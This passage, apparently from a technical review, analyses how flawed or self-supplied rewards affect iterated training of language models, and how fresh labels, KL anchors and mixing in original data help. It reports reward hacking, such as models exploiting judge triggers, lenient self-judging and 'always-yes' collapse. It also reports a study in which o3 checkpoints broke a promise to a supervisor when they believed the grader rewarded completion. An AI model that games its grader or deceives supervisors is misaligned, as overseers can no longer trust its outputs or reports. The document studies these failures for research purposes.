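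Hwang and Hwang proved that, without enough encouragement to explore, nearly every starting distribution in their model concentrates on the answer that was most common at the start. Exploration that treats all answers alike can keep the right answer among the samples but can't move it ahead of a more common wrong one. Hwang and Hwang also tested a bonus for rare answers on the MATH-500 problems, again scored against the known answers. The bonus prevented collapse and raised the chance that at least one of 32 attempts was correct, but lowered the accuracy of single attempts.

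Average accuracy can also hide a loss in the range of problems a model can solve. Across three models in Gupta and Joshi's review, self-rewarded training removed the ability to solve 21.6 percent of the problems and added only 0.7 percent new ones, while average accuracy stayed level or rose. The models had become more reliable on problems they could already solve but had stopped finding rarer solutions.

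### A model that approves its own work

Self-judgement becomes more dangerous if training changes parameters that are used for both writing and judging. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier et al., 2026) tested this on instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points and don't use the word *travel*". A language model turned each prompt into a checklist, a judge answered yes or no to every item, and the reward was based on the share of items the judge approved. The final test was IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can check exactly.

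The seven-billion-parameter model met the requirements on 73.9 percent of the test prompts before training. When it also served as its own judge, this fell to 55.1 percent by step 400. Dash and colleagues attribute the fall to *always-yes collapse*. A model with a separate judge can raise its reward only by writing answers that the judge already approves, but a model that shares parameters with its judge can also do so by becoming a more lenient judge. Nothing in the training objective favours better writing over greater leniency.

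Another of their experiments helps separate this effect from ordinary poor judgement. It used a frozen copy of the starting model as the judge, and after 200 steps the trained model scored 73.8 percent, almost the same as before training. The frozen judge was evidently too weak to improve the model, but it also did no measurable harm. Larger external judges raised the score to between 84 and 85 percent after 500 steps, and training on the exact rules raised it to 88.9 percent.

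Dash and colleagues then stabilized the self-judging version. They trained it on a fixed collection of correctly labelled judgements and on confident judgements of its own recent answers, took eight votes on each item, and penalized "yes" votes on answers that had failed the checklist as a whole. This version reached 77.0 percent, but it ran for only 100 steps, so the result doesn't show whether it would have stayed stable through step 400.

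### Learning what the grader wants

In these cases the model picked up a particular flaw, such as a bias toward length. Training might also teach a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for this habit in checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

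A model that pursues the grader's approval behaves just like one that pursues its developers' intentions as long as the grader and developers want the same thing. To separate the two, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded completing the task at all costs and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The researchers instilled these beliefs through training because a capable model might recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They then gave both copies a programming task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

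| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the rate by 16 percentage points early in the run and by 78 points late in it. Across 14 programming evaluations, later checkpoints also followed the grader's supposed preferences more on harmless matters of coding style. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the checkpoints' behavior changed much less.

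The researchers counted what the model did, so this measurement didn't depend on the original grader's scores. But it comes from a single run, the trend varied between evaluations, and it doesn't show that the graders in that run made mistakes. In the earlier example, the one-in-a-million harmful answer had to turn up by chance before selection could amplify it. A model that reasons about its grader can look for such an answer deliberately, which is why the measurement matters for repeated selection. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak for this kind of manipulation.

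### Training that tolerated poor judges

Other experiments found that an error-prone judge did little harm. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with up to eight billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions. A judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. They compared 12 judges in training and had three much more expensive models, from different companies, grade the results.

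Gemma 4 26B was the judge that gave the best average results for its price. It came within about one percentage point of the best judge in each setting and achieved 95 percent of the available improvement, and its grading cost 98.8 percent less than the expensive models' grading. An even cheaper judge lost about three points on average, but on one set of medical questions it achieved less than half of the improvement.

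A judge's agreement with the expensive models only roughly predicted how well the models trained on its verdicts would perform. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 26B had an agreement score of 0.76 (where 1 is perfect) and produced one of the best models. Qwen3 8B had about the same score, but the models trained on its verdicts ended up worse than before training. One of them, the eight-billion-parameter model, was identical to the judge when training began. Plesner and colleagues don't explain the failure. A judge that is similar to the model being trained may make its mistakes on exactly the answers that model tends to produce.

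The standard in this study was separate from the training judges, but it also consisted of language models, which may share the judges' biases. Two human experts checked 50 of one model's verdicts and found no errors. Plesner and colleagues didn't test for exploitable biases, and they caution that longer training might give different results.

Gupta and Joshi cite two results that strengthen this caution, because they show that a second language model is a weaker check than an exact answer. In a medical study with a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. With a strong judge there was no such trend, but judges that weren't given the list of criteria still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts, so the list had left out something that mattered. In the other study, models trained against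 judges that reason before grading learned to write answers that the gold judge also overrated, and they won 89.6 percent of comparisons on a creative writing benchmark.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

Gupta and Joshi argue that these results fit together once the errors are sorted by kind. An error is *random* if it is equally likely for every answer of the same quality. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 10 percent of wrong answers and wrongly rejects 20 percent of right ones. Right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the advantage of being right is 0.7 instead of 1. In general it is

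J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected).

GRPO and similar methods then learn roughly J times as fast. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below zero it trains the model to give wrong answers. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40 percent of questions, so J was 0.2. A Qwen model's score on MATH-500 still rose from 4.8 to 72.0 percent, versus 75.9 percent with correct rewards.

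The formula has limits. The same review describes a Llama model that collapsed when only 30 percent of the rewards were reversed. Training with a fixed number of steps can also end before a slowed model has caught up.

A *systematic* error depends on some feature of the answer, and a model that can produce that feature at will can exploit the error. Egashira and colleagues gave a checker for arithmetic problems a deliberate flaw: it accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. When the checker instead accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. The model did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the model initially used it. Reflection AI uses the same two quantities to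 forecast which behaviours will grow.

Natural flaws in a judge can be just as destructive. Some language-model judges approve an answer that is only a standard opening phrase, and in one run 94 percent of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In a set of ten otherwise identical runs against a yes-or-no judge, five collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

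Models can't learn to exploit some systematic errors. When programming tests accepted some wrong programs, the training reward rose 8.4 points more than it should have, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps. The flaws differed from task to task, so there was no single trick for the model to learn.

Short experiments can easily miss an exploitable error. In a study that planted eight biases in a judge, models began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Self-supplied rewards that look stable for a few hundred steps have also failed later. In one comparison on large training sets, every self-supplied reward collapsed, by about step 1,000 even under the most stable settings.

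### The strength of the starting model

The effect of a faulty reward can depend on the model and the subject. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles, and tested them on benchmarks with known answers. In one experiment, they replaced a share of the correct answers in the training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science when up to 70 percent of the labels were wrong. Llama models in those subjects, and Qwen models on the less familiar graph puzzles, did worse once about 50 percent of the labels were wrong.

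Results were worse when the rewards used no outside answers. Rewarding a model for its confidence in its own output led to collapse in every setting. Majority voting helped only Qwen models with extra training in mathematics. A general Qwen model improved on science questions at first but collapsed after 500 steps as it settled on a single output.

Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to whether a model's written reasoning supports its answers. Llama reached high training rewards faster than Qwen, but often with reasoning that didn't justify the answer, which suggests that it was memorizing. To test this, they trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and then on worked-out reasoning. The model then improved with wrong labels, with majority voting, and with only eight training problems. Training on final solutions to the same problems, without the reasoning,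 did not produce these improvements. Llama's weakness therefore came from its earlier training, not its design.

A stronger model may also be better at finding exploits, so it is not safer in every respect. In one experiment reported in Gupta and Joshi's review, six models first learned from examples, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two Qwen models then began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, while a Llama model of similar size hardly cheated.

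Testing whether strong models are as tolerant of faulty rewards as they appear also requires a careful choice of benchmark. Completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had seen the test before. Given the first 60 percent of each problem, it could complete 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model. On a newer competition test, most of the gain disappeared. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen, so some of the evidence that faulty rewards are harmless may come from benchmarks the model had already seen.

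## Retraining the reward model with fresh labels

The argument that mild rounds add up to harmful optimization assumes that the reward model makes the same errors in later rounds as in earlier ones, which a frozen reward model always does. Developers can change these errors between rounds by having people compare the current language model's answers and retraining the reward model on the new comparisons, as Anthropic and Meta did for their early chat models.

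### Why reward models go stale

A reward model learns from answers that one version of the language model wrote. Selection and retraining then change what the language model writes, so the reward model has to score answers unlike those it learned from. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes this problem and an early remedy, which was to collect labels throughout training and retrain the reward model 19 times after the first fit. Fresh labels were important for writing summaries but not for simpler tasks that only changed a text's style.

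Selection depends on the reward model's ability to tell excellent answers from good ones, but its high scores are the least reliable. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the initial model's answers mostly earn low rewards, so the reward model learns little about this distinction.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly a reward model's accuracy fades. They describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team regularly added new human comparisons to the old ones and retrained the reward model on all of them. The table shows how often four of these reward models agreed with the annotators, where guessing would give 50 percent.

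| Newest batch in the training data | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On the next batch, each reward model lost about half to three quarters of its advantage over guessing. Adding that batch to the training data restored the accuracy without harming performance on older batches. The table may overstate how stale the reward models became, because users' prompts and the product also changed, and each model had trained on data from the batches where it did well.

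A judge can also stay accurate for a while without new labels. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a fixed judge scored a small Qwen model's answers during 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and the experimenters compared the scores with an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the model's true accuracy throughout, so the judge did not overrate the answers on average. But the run was short, and the questions could be graded with an answer key.

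### What labels on current answers add

In the earlier example, the base model gives a harmful answer once in a million times, and the reward model ranks that answer first. Labellers would need about 350,000 comparisons of the base model's answers to have an even chance of seeing it. After eight rounds of best-of-four, it makes up 6 percent of the model's answers, and 50 comparisons will almost certainly include it. If the reward model learns from the new labels to rank it at the tenth percentile, the next round makes it about 250 times rarer, which cancels roughly four rounds of growth. But the correction comes late, because labellers rarely see the answer until selection has made it common.

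Labels on current answers may also fall outside the scaling law of Aouad and colleagues, in which the selection that labels can support grows only with the logarithm of their number. The law assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing anything about their quality. Comparing answers from a model that has already learned from earlier labels violates this assumption, because those labels influenced which answers the model gives. Aouad and colleagues leave this case to future work, so the following argument is an inference from their model, not their result.

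Dropping the assumption does not by itself raise the upper limit. The paper also treats each answer's quality as independent of the others, so each newly labelled answer is another random draw. The limit can rise only if learning from good answers makes the model's new answers better than average.

In the ideal case, retraining is exact and people always recognize the better answer. With 30 comparisons, they can find the best of 31 answers from the base model, which is on average 2.1 standard deviations above the mean if quality is normally distributed. If they instead use three comparisons in each of ten rounds, they can find the best of four answers from the current model each time. This would be equivalent to selecting the best of 1,048,576 base model answers and would raise average quality by 4.9 standard deviations. No real model could learn so much about a prompt from three comparisons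 per round, but the calculation shows why the same number of labels can improve quality more when they compare answers from the current model.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage of this kind in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They trained a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model and simulated human choices with a much larger reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. One method collected all its labels on the starting model's answers. Another retrained the reward model and the language model from their starting points after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both after every 64. For the same number of labels, the two methods that collected labels on answers from the updated models did much better.

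The best method tested also chose which answers to compare. It used 100 small networks to predict the judge's choice and picked the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about the sentiment of a text, it would compare "positive" with "neutral" rather than with "positive sentiment". This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the result of 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. The tenfold reduction in comparisons therefore comes from both using the current model's answers and choosing carefully which ones to compare.

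Asghari and colleagues also found that earlier methods with continual labelling collapsed partway through training, so fresh labels were not enough to keep training stable. The researchers prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to every training signal.

A cheaper approach is to reweight the old labels. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly retrains the reward model on the original comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current language model is more likely to produce. The method improved results on summaries and chat without new labels.

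Reweighting becomes less useful as the model moves away, because a few old answers end up with most of the weight. A standard estimate of how many equally weighted examples a weighted set is worth divides its size by the average squared density ratio. For a model equivalent to best-of-N, the remaining fraction is

(2N − 1)/N².

When labelled answers from the base model are reweighted to match the current model, their effective sample size is 44 percent of their actual number after one round of best-of-four. After five rounds it is 0.2 percent, so 10,000 labelled answers from the base model would be worth about 20 from the current one.

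### Four iterations with a simulated labeller

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether repeated relabelling prevents overoptimization in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold reward in place of human labellers. The language model had 410 million parameters, and the proxy reward models had 70 million or, in some runs, 160 million.

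In each of four iterations, the current model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better answer in each pair. Wolf and colleagues trained a new proxy reward model on these choices, then trained the language model against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. This is much more optimization than a single round of best-of-four. They varied three parts of the procedure, ran almost every configuration with eight random seeds, and measured the gold reward on 2,000 unseen instructions.

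| Decision | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which comparisons train the new proxy | All so far, only the latest 1,000, or a fixed-size mixture from every iteration | Using all of them worked best |
| How to combine the proxies | The latest proxy alone, the average score, the lowest score, or one proxy with averaged parameters | Averaging scores or parameters added little with 70-million-parameter proxies, but average and lowest scores worked much better with larger ones |
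| Where the language model starts each iteration | The base model, the latest model, or a point between earlier models | Restarting from the base model was the most reliable |

In the first iteration, the gold reward fell below its starting level once the model was more than about 200 nats from the base model. By the fourth iteration, models that restarted from the base model kept a positive gold reward at that distance, whichever comparisons the proxy was trained on. The gap between proxy and gold scores shrank over the iterations but never closed. Gains levelled off after about three iterations, and some overoptimization remained in every configuration.

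The advantage of pooling comes from having more labels as well as fresher ones. By the fourth iteration, a pooled proxy had learned from 4,000 comparisons and the others from 1,000. Gao and colleagues had found that proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance, so the extra data alone could have helped considerably. Wolf and colleagues report no control run with 4,000 comparisons of the base model's answers.

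The runs that used only the latest 1,000 comparisons are better evidence that fresh labels help. Their proxies had no more labels than the first proxy, but the labels covered newer answers, and the results improved clearly. Among these runs, those that restarted from the base model had only four seeds.

Even a retrained proxy became less accurate again within an iteration. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, because averages can hide errors among the highest scores. The mismatch shrank until the model's answers resembled those in the proxy's training data, then grew as the answers moved away from that data. This happened in every iteration, most rapidly in the first. They also considered whether repeated retraining would eventually produce a reward model that further retraining leaves unchanged. A known proof of this requires that small changes in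 the reward model cause only small changes in the answers, and PPO doesn't generally meet that condition.

### When a better judge comes too late

Fresh labels repair the reward model, but the language model may already have learned bad behavior from the reward model's errors. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, models that continued from their overoptimized predecessors got worse again in the second iteration, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. With comparisons mixed the same way, models that restarted from the base model improved in every iteration.

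Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety after long optimization, which leaves even a perfect judge little to select from. Labels that only compare poor answers with each other also provide little information.

A compromise is to start each iteration from parameters between those at the start and end of the previous iteration. This improved results steadily on average, especially with larger proxies, but it did not fix the runs that had gone most badly wrong. Restarting from the base model avoided this problem but discarded whatever the model had learned well.

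Overoptimization can also happen between two batches of real labels, as it did with Meta's character models. When Nie and colleagues compared version 12 with its predecessor, the reward model for user conversations scored the new answers higher 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent. Another reward model, trained on internal conversations, scored them higher only 43.7 percent of the time. In a seven-day test, the breadth of user engagement hardly changed and its depth fell by 2.9 percent.

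The next versions improved again after the team decided to keep the reward models' preference for a new version below 65 percent. The team restarted fine-tuning from Llama 3.1 for each version, so later versions did not inherit version 12's parameters. This may have made recovery easier, as restarts did for Wolf and colleagues.

### When the judge supplies its own labels

Retraining on current answers doesn't help much if the old judge also labels them. Chen and Pan (*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, 2026) studied a model that both creates images and judges whether they match the prompt. They compared its judgements with the average score from three separate models trained on human preferences. With the judge frozen, the rank correlation between the two fell from 0.76 to 0.18 as the generator moved about 12 nats from its starting point.

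Chen and Pan then ran five rounds of 2,000 training steps. Between rounds, they updated the judge on the generator's current images, using the judge's own verdicts as labels, and froze it again. Agreement with the outside scorers recovered briefly after each update and then declined. The median peak across three seeds fell from 0.50 after the first update to 0.19 after the fourth.

In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the proxies came closer to the gold reward with each iteration. The two experiments differ in almost every detail, but the source of the labels is a likely reason for the opposite trends. If a judge wrongly approves an image, training it on that approval reinforces the mistake, while training it on a label from an outside source can correct it.

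Chen and Pan used outside scores directly as rewards, but didn't test updating the judge with outside labels. On GenEval, a test of whether images contain what the prompt asked for, the original generator scored 0.495. Training with a judge frozen early in the run lowered the score to 0.449. When the outside scorers replaced that judge for one image in 16, the score rose to 0.544.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) reports better results from another way of updating the reward model without new human labels. The reward model learns from comparisons between the language model's answers before and after an update. This method depends on the update having improved the answers. If the update made them worse, a reward model that learned to prefer the newer answers would reinforce the harm.

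### Weekly batches of human labels

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic updated its reward models and chat models about once a week with fresh human feedback. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains that the newest models talked with crowdworkers, whose choices became training data for the next versions.

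Meta also collected comparisons weekly for *Llama 2*. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and rated how much better the chosen answer was. Annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons over 14 batches. The researchers thought it important to label the latest model's answers before each new round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly on unfamiliar answers. They also kept about 1.5 million older comparisons from public datasets and saw no harm from them.

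Meta later handled old labels differently for the image-understanding part of Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the team kept only recent batches and dropped those from models that were too different from the current one. But these labels trained the model directly through DPO, without a reward model, so this choice doesn't contradict Wolf and colleagues' finding about pooling. Nie and colleagues, who pooled everything, think their batches worked well together because they had kept the instructions to annotators nearly constant.

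### The rising cost of useful labels

Every refresh takes time, because people must compare the new answers before the next reward model can be trained. More frequent refreshes bring larger gains but require more retraining. Asghari and colleagues reduced the work of retraining by updating their existing models instead of starting again. Pooling comparisons also adds to the training, since each new reward model has more of them to learn from.

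Labels also become less informative as the answers improve. In *Llama 2*, the share of pairs that annotators rated as nearly equal grew over successive batches. Its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of pairs with a clear winner but only 54.7 percent of near-ties.

If 80 percent of people prefer the better of two answers, a majority vote of seven people identifies it more than 95 percent of the time. If only 55 percent prefer it, reaching 95 percent takes about 270 votes. A developer who buys the same number of labels for every round may therefore learn less from each new batch, even though all the answers come from the current model.

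### Whether human labellers count as gold

More labels bring a reward model closer to what the labellers choose, which may differ from what they would choose after careful checking. A tired labeller who clicks at random only adds noise, but one who picks the longer or neater answer to save time creates a systematic error. New labels from the same person will contain the same error.

Nie and colleagues had three annotators judge each pair to measure the effect of disagreement. Training raised the reward model's accuracy only from 59.0 to 60.2 percent when it was scored against the choice of one randomly picked annotator. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8 to 71.0 percent. Single labels were good enough for training but too noisy to show clearly that the reward model had improved.

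Fresh labels can't remove a bias that the annotators share. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. A reward model that fits their choices scores the wrong answer 0.41 points higher, since ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. More labels from similar people would only make that figure more precise. In this case, the same error remains in the score after every round of retraining, even though the reward model changes.

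Meta's team had a similar problem when emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12. The team was already filtering out pairs whose answers differed too much in emoji count, and it kept collecting new comparisons. It reduced emoji use by changing the annotator instructions and the mix of training data. User engagement had helped reveal the problem, but engagement is also a proxy, because people may keep talking to a character for reasons other than benefiting from it.

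The simulations by Wolf et al. and Asghari et al. can't reveal this kind of failure because the model that supplied the labels also evaluated the results. Any answer that fooled that model counted as a real improvement.

It is therefore better to treat quick human comparisons as another proxy, though retraining the language model doesn't directly change them. They come closer to a gold reward when labellers have the time, knowledge and tools to check what they read. Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too difficult for people as AI answers grow more complex. They suggest that an AI could help by explaining why one answer is better, with a person checking the explanation. That could make hard-to-spot errors easier to find, but it would also give the AI another chance to persuade the labeller.

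## Holding the model near its starting point

Fresh labels help only if the labellers recognize the reward model's mistakes. Developers can limit the damage from unnoticed mistakes by tying the model to an *anchor*, a distribution they already trust. They can penalize the model's KL divergence from the fixed base model or from a reference model that they update during training. They can also restart from the base model in every round and carry over only the data, or mix original data or parameters back in.

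### Fixed and moving references

With a fixed anchor and a penalty of weight c, the optimum gives each output a probability proportional to its base probability × e^(r/c), where r is its score. This optimum is the same however many rounds developers run. Take again the one-in-a-million harmful answer that scores two points above all the others, which are tied. With c = 1, its probability rises to 7.4 in a million and stays there. But the penalty has to be strong enough for the gap in scores. With c = 0.2, the answer settles at about 2 percent of outputs, and with c = 0.1, at more than 99 percent.

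If the anchor moves to the latest model after each round, i rounds have the same optimum as a fixed anchor with a penalty i times weaker. Even with a strong penalty of c = 4, each round multiplies the harmful answer's odds by 1.65, so it makes up more than half of the outputs after 28 rounds. A fixed anchor with the same penalty would hold it at 1.65 in a million. A moving anchor therefore slows the model's drift without limiting its total distance. BOND's moving anchor has this effect by design.

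Developers move the reference model because a fixed one eventually stops progress. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a long reinforcement learning run in which the KL term increasingly dominated the training objective and the updates shrank. The developers periodically replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model, and the model kept improving.

A moving reference model can do more than weaken the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the gold reward. A one-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 62.2 percent of the time when the reference model was fixed and 78.1 percent when it moved. Two of the three other models also improved, and the third stayed about the same. Weakening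 the fixed penalty did not produce the same gain, although the optimum should have been the same. The researchers think that long training between resets leads the model to *flat* solutions, where small changes in the parameters barely change the score, and that reward models are more accurate there. On a set of general instructions, however, the moving reference model did no better than the fixed one for two of three model sizes.

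### When a fixed penalty pays

Ackermann and colleagues also measured the drawbacks of a fixed penalty and the problems it prevents. They trained two Qwen models on the GSM8K mathematics problems, with either an exact checker or a small language model as the judge. The table gives the share of test problems solved.

| Training | Exact checker, 0.5 billion parameters | Exact checker, 1.5 billion | Model as judge, 0.5 billion | Model as judge, 1.5 billion |
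|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| Fixed KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Penalty on steep solutions | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

With the exact checker, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and gave it little protection. With the judge, the penalty kept the model useful. Without it, the smaller model learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags, and ended up useless. Its true accuracy peaked early in those runs, so stopping at the right moment might also have saved some of the gain, as Gao and colleagues' results would suggest.

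Several developers have dropped the KL penalty for tasks with exact checkers, which fits the left half of the table. Instead of anchoring the model, the method in the last row penalizes steep solutions directly and lets the model move any distance from the base model. This method can still miss errors, because a reward model can also be wrong across a broad, flat region.

### What a restart removes

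If the latest model supplies the samples, the effects of earlier selection remain in the data even when every round restarts from the base model's parameters. In that case, with exact retraining, the restart has no effect, although it looks like the strictest way to hold the model near its starting point.

A restart does remove damage that the data doesn't carry, such as the loss of variety that kept Wolf and colleagues' overoptimized models from recovering. Tencent gives a similar reason for restarting in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for robots. The team wanted to avoid inheriting the narrow range of outputs left by a stage of reinforcement learning. After that stage, they had the trained model write four solutions to each question, kept about a million that reached the right answer by sound reasoning, and used them to train a fresh copy from the pre-training checkpoint.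 The fresh copy still learned its reasoning from the trained model, so it also picked up any habit that passed the filters.

The source of the answers matters more than restarting from the base model each round. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), every round also fine-tunes the same base model on all the data collected so far. But a strong outside labeller writes the answers and the loop selects only the questions, so flaws in the model's own answers don't pass directly into the next round.

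Keeping the old data slows the compounding considerably. Suppose each restarted model learns from equal batches of best-of-four winners from every round so far, as in AUXSPEC, where developers trained on everything they had collected. The early batches contain few copies of a rare top-scoring answer and dilute the later ones. After k rounds, the answer is

(k + 1)(k + 2)(k + 3)/6

times as likely as at the start, for as long as it remains rare. After ten rounds this is 286 times, compared with about a million when each batch replaces the last. The growth now follows the cube of the number of rounds instead of an exponential, but it doesn't stop.

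Accumulating data helps more in loops without selection. Models that train repeatedly on their own unselected output get worse, which researchers call *model collapse*. According to *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026), earlier work found that this decline has no limit if new output replaces the old data, but stays bounded if the data accumulates.

### How much original data is enough

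Developers can also add original data to every round. Let a share m of each round's training data come from the base model or its original data, and let the rest be best-of-n winners from the latest model. If x is the current probability of the top-scoring answer and x₀ its base probability, then exact retraining gives

new x = m x₀ + (1 − m)(1 − (1 − x)^n).

While the answer is rare, the last bracket is close to n times x. Each round therefore multiplies the answer's probability by n(1 − m) and adds a small constant. The multiplication stops only if n(1 − m) is below 1, which means

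m > 1 − 1/n.

For best-of-four, more than three quarters of the data must be original. The table tracks the one-in-a-million answer. The last column shows how often the final model beats the base model by reward model score.

| Original share | Probability after ten rounds | Probability in the long run | Long-run win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.15% | 46% | 74% |
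| 0.7 | 24 in a million | 12% | 63% |
| 0.75 | 8.5 in a million | 0.07% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 3.7 in a million | 4 in a million | 57.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 in a million | 1.5 in a million | 53% |

Keeping half of the training data original delays the harmful answer's takeover but does not prevent it. The method looks effective for ten rounds, but the harmful answer's frequency reaches 15 percent after 17 rounds and 40 percent after 20. When 80 percent of the data is original, the frequency never exceeds four times its base level.

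Mixing in original data gives up much of the improvement over the base model. One round of best-of-four without any original data also caps every output at four times its base probability, and its winners beat the base model 80 percent of the time, compared with 57.5 percent with mixing. A team that can choose when to stop would do better to run one such round and stop. Mixing makes more sense if the loop has to continue, for example because each new model trains on web data that includes its predecessors' output.

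Ferbach and colleagues proved a theorem with the same threshold. They describe the mixture by λ, the amount of selected data per unit of original data, and require λ < 1/(n − 1). The original share is 1/(1 + λ), so this is the condition m > 1 − 1/n in other symbols. Their theorem then limits the KL divergence from the original distribution, in every round, to

−ln(1 − λ(n − 1)).

For best-of-four and m = 0.8, λ is 0.25 and the limit is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, which is the logarithm of the fourfold cap. The model in the table ends up much closer to its starting point, at about 0.06 nats. Below the threshold, the theorem gives no limit.

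The theorem concerns a soft choice, in which the highest-scoring candidate doesn't always win, so its condition is stricter than necessary for many scores. If the harmful answer scores two points above the others, a soft choice among four candidates makes it at most 2.8 times as likely each round, and an original share of 65 percent is enough to stop the growth. Best-of-four makes a rare top-scoring answer 4 times as likely however small the gap, so the theorem's threshold is exact in that case.

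Ferbach and colleagues also proved that the mixed loop always raises the average of e^r above that of the original distribution. But with m = 0.8, the guaranteed gain is only about an eighth of that from one round of pure selection. In their experiment with small pictures, two thirds of the mixture was real data. The average score rose and then levelled off, and the proportions of the ten classes stayed roughly equal. Without real pictures, they had become unequal.

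Loops without selection need much less original data, because the data only has to correct retraining errors, not counter a steady push towards high scores. Ferbach and colleagues showed that such a loop can be stable with any share of generated data if it starts near the best model and that model fits the data closely enough. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) recommends real data in every round and notes that the safe share of generated data depends on the task. A share of original data that proved safe in a study without selection may be far too small for a loop with selection.

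### Blending probabilities instead of data

In *Faster WIND*, Yang, Mei and colleagues analyse another kind of mixture. Instead of pooling two sets of data, they multiply the two distributions together, each raised to a power:

new model ∝ (best-of-n winners)^a × (base model)^(1−a).

Their full rule also includes the current model with a power of its own, which lets developers take smaller steps.

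If scores are in effect continuous, this loop is easy to follow. Suppose the current model is equivalent to a best-of-N draw from the base model. Multiplying out the powers shows that the next model is equivalent to best-of-N′, with

N′ = a n N + 1 − a.

N settles at a finite value only if a × n is below 1, so the base model's power must exceed 1 − 1/n, the same threshold as before. For n = 4 and a base power of 0.8, N settles at 4. The final model is exactly the best-of-four distribution, which has a win rate of 80 percent and makes no output more than four times as likely as in the base model. Pooling data in the same proportions gave a win rate of 57.5 percent under the same cap. Multiplying the probabilities suppresses any answer that is rare among the winners, while pooling keeps many of the base model's worst answers. Developers can't make this blend by combining datasets, so they have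 to train the model towards it.

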